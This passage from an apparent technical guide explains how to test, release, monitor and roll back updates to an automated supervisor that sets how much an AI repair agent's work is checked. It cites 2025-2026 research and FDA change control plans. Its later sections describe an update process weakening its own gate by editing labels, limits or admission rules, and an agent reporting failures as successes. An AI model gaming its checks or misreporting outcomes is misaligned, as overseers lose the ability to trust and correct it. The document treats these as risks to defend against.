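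For the repair with the rewritten test, an engineer can restore the original test and rerun it. If it passes, the supervisor admits the outcome as a verified success. The expired login takes longer to investigate. If holding the command caused the failure, the outcome stays out of s and goes into a separate count of repairs that the checks broke. The company needs this count to decide whether u is too high.

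An engineer can restore a test in a few minutes, but tracing an expired login might take an afternoon. If the engineer clears only the quick cases, the held outcomes that reach the average will again be those that are easy to check. When the queue is too long to finish, the company should randomly pick which cases to review.

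## Testing, releasing and reversing an update

An update can make the policy worse even if every outcome it used was rightly admitted. In the running example, the update also takes effect before anyone can check whether it made the policy worse, because the supervisor records a result, changes u and applies the new value to the next repair. The company could instead treat the update rule's output as a candidate that replaces the incumbent (the policy now in use) only after passing a test.

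### Computing a candidate

The company first copies the admitted outcomes up to a cutoff date and computes the candidate from that copy alone, so later repairs can serve as test cases. It should set the date in advance, or somebody could wait for a lucky run of repairs before making the copy.

Suppose the frozen record contains 200 repairs at u = 0.40, of which 96% succeeded. The rule gives 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.96) = −0.03, so the candidate is u = 0.37. The rule should run only once on this record. If it ran once per outcome with the average near 0.96, u would reach its floor of 0.20 after seven outcomes, even though the agent was never tested at 0.20 in any of the 200 repairs.

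A change this small is hard to test. Suppose ten percentage points less checking lowers the success rate by five points. At u = 0.37 the agent would succeed on 94.5% of repairs, and the company would need about 1,600 repairs at each setting before the difference from the 96% at u = 0.40 was twice its standard error. At u = 0.30 the success rate would be 91%, still above the target, and the company would need only about 190 repairs at each setting. The company may therefore do better to test larger changes, such as a move from 0.40 to 0.30, and to run tests less often.

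### Comparing it with the incumbent

The fairest test gives both policies the same held-out faults on a copy of the company's software. Suppose the incumbent repairs 184 of 200 faults and the candidate repairs 186, including ten that the incumbent missed, but fails on eight that the incumbent fixed. A ten-to-eight split could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't show which policy is better. The eight new failures could still matter a great deal if they were all in the payment system.

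Some of those losses may be due to chance, because a language-model agent doesn't do the same thing every time. The company can check by running the incumbent again on the same 200 faults. If the incumbent fails on seven that it fixed the first time, the candidate's eight losses could also be due to chance.

The same problem affects a test made up only of past successes. Suppose the company collects 50 faults that the incumbent fixed, and the incumbent had a 90% chance of fixing each one. An equally good candidate would fail on about five of them, and would fix all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. A rule that the candidate must fix every fault the incumbent fixed would therefore almost always reject an equally good candidate, and would almost always reject the incumbent itself if it were retested.

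Held-out cases also become a less reliable test the more often they are reused. If the company tests twenty candidates that are no better than the incumbent, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### Preserving earlier successes exactly

A stricter test is possible when the system behaves identically every time it starts from the same state. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) applies one to simulated humanoid robots that follow a recorded motion while being pushed. The original controller stays fixed. Each update searches for a push that makes the robot fail, then for a correction that lets it recover. An entry rule determines from the robot's observations when the correction takes over.

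Even if the old skills are unchanged, a new entry rule could switch to the wrong skill in the middle of a run that used to succeed. Li and colleagues therefore fit the entry rule so that it stays off in every state recorded during the protected successful runs. The candidate must then reproduce the new recovery without help and replay every protected run exactly.

This works because the old and new controllers start in the same state. While the new entry rule is off, both send the same command, so both reach the same next state. The rule is off in every state of the recorded run, so both controllers go through the same states for the whole run.

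The table shows how many of 48 new pushes each controller survived. The last column is for a controller that has the same corrections, but whose entry rules were refitted without protecting earlier successes.

| | Original controller | After the updates | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First robot, first motion | 5 | 33 | 46 |
| First robot, second motion | 22 | 38 | 42 |
| Second robot, first motion | 20 | 33 | 35 |
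| Second robot, second motion | 13 | 18 | 21 |
| Total of 192 | 60 | 122 | 144 |

The protected updates gained 62 recoveries and lost none of the original 60 successes. Without protection, the controllers recovered from 33 more pushes but failed on 11 that the protected ones survived, and eight of the runs that protection had covered no longer reached the end. Li and colleagues also tried protecting only the runs that would otherwise have changed, but this regained none of the 33 extra recoveries.

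The evidence for repeated updates is weaker than these totals suggest. On the second robot, the first update made the controller fail on one push that the original had survived, and the second update repaired this. The original screen allowed no such loss at any stage, so Li and colleagues relaxed it after seeing the result. They then repeated the process twice. Both repeats gained recoveries without losing any, but stopped after one skill. An update may target only failures that the original and current controllers share, so it can't target a failure that an earlier update caused.

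The proof also covers only the recorded simulator runs. Exact replay wouldn't work for the company's agent because its runs differ even when nothing has changed.

### Bounding a candidate before its release

A designer can restrict what an update can produce instead of testing each candidate afterwards. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for a neural network that has learned one task safely and must now learn another. The method starts with a function that marks the unsafe actions in each state of the old task, then computes a box around the network's current parameters. Every network in the box chooses a safe action in every old-task state that has an unsafe one. After each training step, the algorithm clips any parameter that has left the box, just as the supervisor clips u.

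The certificate relies on the total probability that the network assigns to safe actions. If a state has three safe actions that together have more than 75% of the probability, at least one of them must have more than 25%. Any unsafe action must have less than 25%, so the most likely action is safe. The guarantee holds only if there are finitely many states and actions, each of those states has at least one safe action, the starting network is already safe by this margin, and the policy always takes its most likely action.

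In one test, the network had to cross a small grid without falling into holes, then learn a second grid with the holes in different places. After ordinary retraining, only 10% of its runs on the old grid were safe. A common method that discourages changes to important parameters raised this to 60%, and SafeAdapt raised it to 100%. All three networks always completed the new grid. In a second environment, all three stayed safe on every run of the old task, so SafeAdapt's advantage there appeared only in states that those runs didn't visit.

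SafeAdapt doesn't guarantee safety on the new task. The box may not contain a network that does the new task well, and a network that never reaches its goal can satisfy the certificate.

The company can't list every state of its software, so a statistical limit may suit it better. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how much more often a new policy may take an action than a policy already known to be safe. If the safe policy takes an action 1% of the time and the new policy takes it 20% of the time, a cap of five times the safe policy's rate reduces the 20% to 5%. The method then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

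The method chooses the cap by estimating how much harm the capped candidate would do, using reweighted outcomes from earlier policies, the first of which was the safe policy. It starts with a low cap and raises it until any further increase would push the estimate, plus an allowance for the next unknown outcome, above the user's tolerance. Average harm then stays below that tolerance plus a term for how much the cap would change if one outcome in the data were different.

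In a test that imitated protein design, more than 80% of an uncapped model's proposals eventually broke the constraints. The method kept that rate under control. At fairly loose tolerances (above 60%), it also found slightly better designs, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. The exact weights take too much computation, so the experiments used estimates, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Prinster and colleagues guarantee an average, not the safety of any particular action, so a policy could stay within the tolerance overall while doing most of its damage on one rare kind of repair. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of cases stays the same.

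### Choosing when to release

In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) set the release dates before the candidate updates exist. They limit the expected number of updates that perform worse than the policy they replace, and look for the schedule with the highest average performance within that limit. The expected number is the sum of each update's chance of being worse, even if bad updates tend to occur together.

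Suppose a policy in training improves by an average of μ per period, with random variation σ. After h periods, the expected improvement is μh and its standard deviation is σ√h. If the total change is normally distributed,

chance that an update is worse = Φ(−μ√h / σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table uses μ/σ = 0.2. On average, the policy in use is half a waiting period behind the newest one.

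| Periods between releases, h | Chance that an update is worse | Expected worse updates in 1,000 periods | Average delay in periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16% | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 8% | 1.6 | 25 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.2 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 100 |

By the same formula, tightening the budget from 1 to 0.01 worse updates per 1,000 periods makes the wait between releases less than four times as long. A budget of 1 allows a release about every 60 periods, a budget of 0.1 about every 125, and a budget of 0.01 about every 205.

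When learning speeds up or slows down, updating at equal intervals wastes part of the budget. Zhou and colleagues estimate the value and risk of every possible switch from past training runs, then use a program to find the best combination. In a simulation with clear, steady improvement and a budget of 0.01, their schedule captured 82% of the benefit of updating at every opportunity, compared with 53% for the best regular schedule. They also report that their schedule did at least as well as the alternatives on data from a large stroke trial, but this was nearly guaranteed because the program searched all the schedules and used the same estimates for every method.

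The important assumption for a self-updating controller is that releasing a policy doesn't change the data used to train later ones. This assumption fails for the supervisor, because u affects which repairs succeed and so what the record contains. If a release halved μ/σ to 0.1, the chance of a worse update at h = 100 would be 16% instead of 2%. If the altered data made later candidates worse on average, with μ/σ = −0.1, the chance would be 84%, and waiting longer would increase it.

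The budget also counts all bad updates equally. An update that lowers success by a tenth of a percentage point uses as much of the budget as one that deletes the company's customer records. The company can use a schedule like this to decide when to propose a candidate, but it should still test each one.

### Releasing narrowly and watching

A candidate that passes its tests may still fail on real repairs. The company could assign a random tenth of repairs to the candidate and the rest to the incumbent, after writing down a rule for stopping the trial. For example, it might return all repairs to the incumbent if six or more of the candidate's first 20 fail.

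| Candidate's true success rate | Chance that the rule stops it |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 87% |

The rule quickly detects a severe decline but usually misses a moderate one, so the company needs a longer comparison before it expands the release. Repeating the same test on 20 separate blocks would stop a good candidate about 20% of the time, so the written rule should also specify the number of blocks.

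### Restoring the old version

*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) describes a program that accepts or reverses each step of a neural network's training. After each proposed step, the program measures the network's error on 16 fixed examples excluded from training. If the error exceeds a running average of earlier accepted values by more than a set tolerance, the program restores the last accepted state.

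It restores the optimizer's memory as well as the network. Many training methods store recent changes and use them to compute the next one, so if only the network were restored, the rejected step could still affect later ones.

In the experiments, the training program multiplied the network's gradients by 300 for ten steps, making the proposed changes far too large. Across 20 repetitions with an image classifier and 20 with a small text model, the rollback program reduced the peak error and sped up recovery. The failures were severe and artificial, the runs lasted only 250 steps, and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed. The experiments also don't show how well the method handles a gradual decline.

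The acceptance rule allows a gradual decline, because each accepted version can be slightly worse than the running average and so lower the standard for the next. Or's bound permits the error to rise by the full tolerance at each step. The true worst case is slower because the average moves slowly, but the total decline still has no limit. If the company's tolerance were five percentage points in the success rate and its running average had a weight of 0.1, each release could lower the standard by half a point. After 20 releases the standard could be ten points lower without any candidate failing its test. The company should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed old version.

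Restoring u alone wouldn't return the supervisor to its old state. Suppose s falls to 0.75 during a failed release and the company sets u back to 0.40. Even if the next repair succeeds, s is only 0.775 and the rule raises u to 0.45. The company also needs to restore s, the agent's version and the agent's memory. It should keep the outcomes from the failed release, labelled with the candidate's version, because they show what went wrong. Rolling back the policy won't undo the damage that bad repairs have already done to the software.

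### What each guarantee depends on

| Source | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Protected runs stay identical | The system is deterministic and can restart from the same state |
| Anisimov and colleagues | The policy takes no action marked unsafe in the old task | States and actions are finite, the markings are right and the starting policy is safe |
| Prinster and colleagues | Average harm stays close to or below a chosen tolerance | A safe policy exists, action probabilities are known and the mix of cases is stable |
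| Zhou and colleagues | The expected number of worse updates stays within a budget | Estimates from past runs are accurate and releases don't affect training data |
| Or | No accepted step is much worse than the recent average | The test examples reflect real performance and old states can be restored completely |

None of these methods can detect wrong labels. If the agent reports most of its failures as successes, a candidate could meet a 5% tolerance while failing on 10% of repairs. Exact preservation could be worse, because if a failed repair entered the protected set as a success, every later version would have to reproduce it.

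### Protecting the gate

Each of these safeguards is a test that an update must pass before it takes effect, and it stops working if the update process can change the test. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows why a self-improving system might change the test even if it only makes changes that look beneficial.

Their example is a program that sorts numbers into two classes using a polynomial. It makes the polynomial more complex whenever this improves its score on the available data. Without a limit on complexity, the program can eventually fit any set of labels, including random ones, so a good fit is no evidence that it will classify new cases correctly. Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee for all possible data distributions still holds after self-modification only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything the system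 could turn itself into. Capacity here is roughly the largest number of cases that the available rules could fit no matter how those cases were labelled.

One proposed rule accepts a new version only if it meets two conditions. It must belong to a family of limited capacity that the designer chose before seeing the test data, and it must beat the old version on that data by more than 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely error in measuring the performance of any member of the family, and τ is the minimum real improvement required. Because ε covers the whole family, the same test data can be used repeatedly.

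That protection needs a lot of data. Suppose the company allows 13 values of u, from 0.20 to 0.80 in steps of 0.05. A standard bound with 95% confidence gives ε = 0.125 for 200 held-out repairs. The candidate would have to beat the incumbent by more than 25 percentage points, which is impossible if the incumbent succeeds 90% of the time. With 5,000 repairs, the margin falls to five points plus τ. The rule also limits the number of releases. If the incumbent fails on 10% of repairs and τ is two points, at most five updates can pass.

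These guarantees hold only while the gate stays in force. A system that picks changes by their immediate benefit may treat weakening the gate as an improvement, because a looser gate can let it make more of those changes. A second gate could protect the first, but it would need protection too. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem, but they suggest keeping the gate fixed, enforcing it from outside the system, or allowing only changes that provably keep the same limit on capacity.

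The supervisor doesn't need to be clever, or to have any aim beyond reducing its shortfall, for this to matter. If its update rule could change these parts of the system, each could reduce the shortfall without improving a single repair:

- **Labels.** Counting a repair as successful when the program merely starts would raise s immediately.
- **Limits.** Lowering the floor of u by 0.05 whenever u rests there would take it from 0.20 to zero in four changes, each within the step limit.
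- **Admission rules.** A distress detector that flagged more of the agent's failures would remove them from the average.

The target of 0.9, the held-out repairs, the stopping rule and the saved copy of the incumbent need the same protection. The supervisor and the agent should be able to use them but not edit them.

Engineers will sometimes have to correct the gate, because otherwise it will repeat its mistakes, as Gubernaut's first version would have kept treating apologies as hostility. But they shouldn't change it while a candidate is waiting for a decision, since they could end up adjusting the test until the candidate passes. They can try the new gate on old candidates whose results they already know, and apply it only to later candidates.

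### Declaring changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal version of this arrangement for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes planned updates in advance in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA clears or approves the device, the manufacturer can make the changes covered by the plan without a new marketing application for each one, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Some modifications still require a new submission.

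The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued on 18 August 2025. It replaced a version from December 2024. Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), a law firm's summary of the earlier version, lists three things that a plan should declare:

- the planned modifications;
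- the method for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The 2024 version also added a section on version control (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*). The law firm Knobbe Martens says FDA guidance documents aren't legally enforceable in themselves. The agency has also planned final guidance on such plans for medical devices more generally (FDA, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*).

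The three headings also suit the company's supervisor well, although it isn't a medical device. Under planned modifications, the company could declare that u may move between 0.2 and 0.8, by at most 0.10 per tested release. The method would cover the freezing date, the held-out repairs, the pass mark, the narrow release and the rule for restoring the incumbent. The impact assessment would describe what the agent could damage if u were too low, and what the checks could slow down or break if u were too high. A new definition of success would fall outside the plan and need a separate decision.

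A declared plan makes it harder to change the pass mark after seeing a result. The tests may still be poor, so the company also has to watch for signs that they aren't working.

### Warning signs to log

A setting that stays at its bound is the easiest warning sign to see. Candidate updates that repeatedly reach the maximum change per release deserve the same attention.

A change in the mix of labels can do harm even when the overall success rate is steady. Suppose 10% of repairs fail throughout, but the share recorded as timeouts rises from 2% to 7% of all repairs. If the supervisor excludes timeouts as distress, s settles around 0.97 instead of 0.92, although the agent fixes no more faults than before. The server may have become slower, or the labelling may have changed. To check the labelling, the company can have the supervisor relabel the same 100 old repairs every month. If their labels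 change, the labelling is the cause.

A falling admission rate slows the controller as a stricter admission rule would, but without anyone choosing it. The cause may be a lasting overload, a growing backlog of reviews or a rule that no longer fits the work. The share of candidates that pass the gate can also fall. In the robot study, every new success adds states in which later corrections must stay off, so Li and colleagues expect the number of new skills to level off eventually.

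The most serious sign is a growing gap between audited and recorded success. Suppose recorded success stays at 92% while an engineer checks 50 randomly chosen repairs each month. The engineer finds one false success in the first month, three in the second and six in the third, with no false failures, so the gap grows from 2 to 12 percentage points. If the true rate of such errors were still 2%, fewer than one monthly check in a thousand would find six or more. The agent may have started producing work that its labeller wrongly accepts. The company should stop releasing candidates until it knows why, because the same wrong labels are probably in both the frozen evidence and the held-out test.
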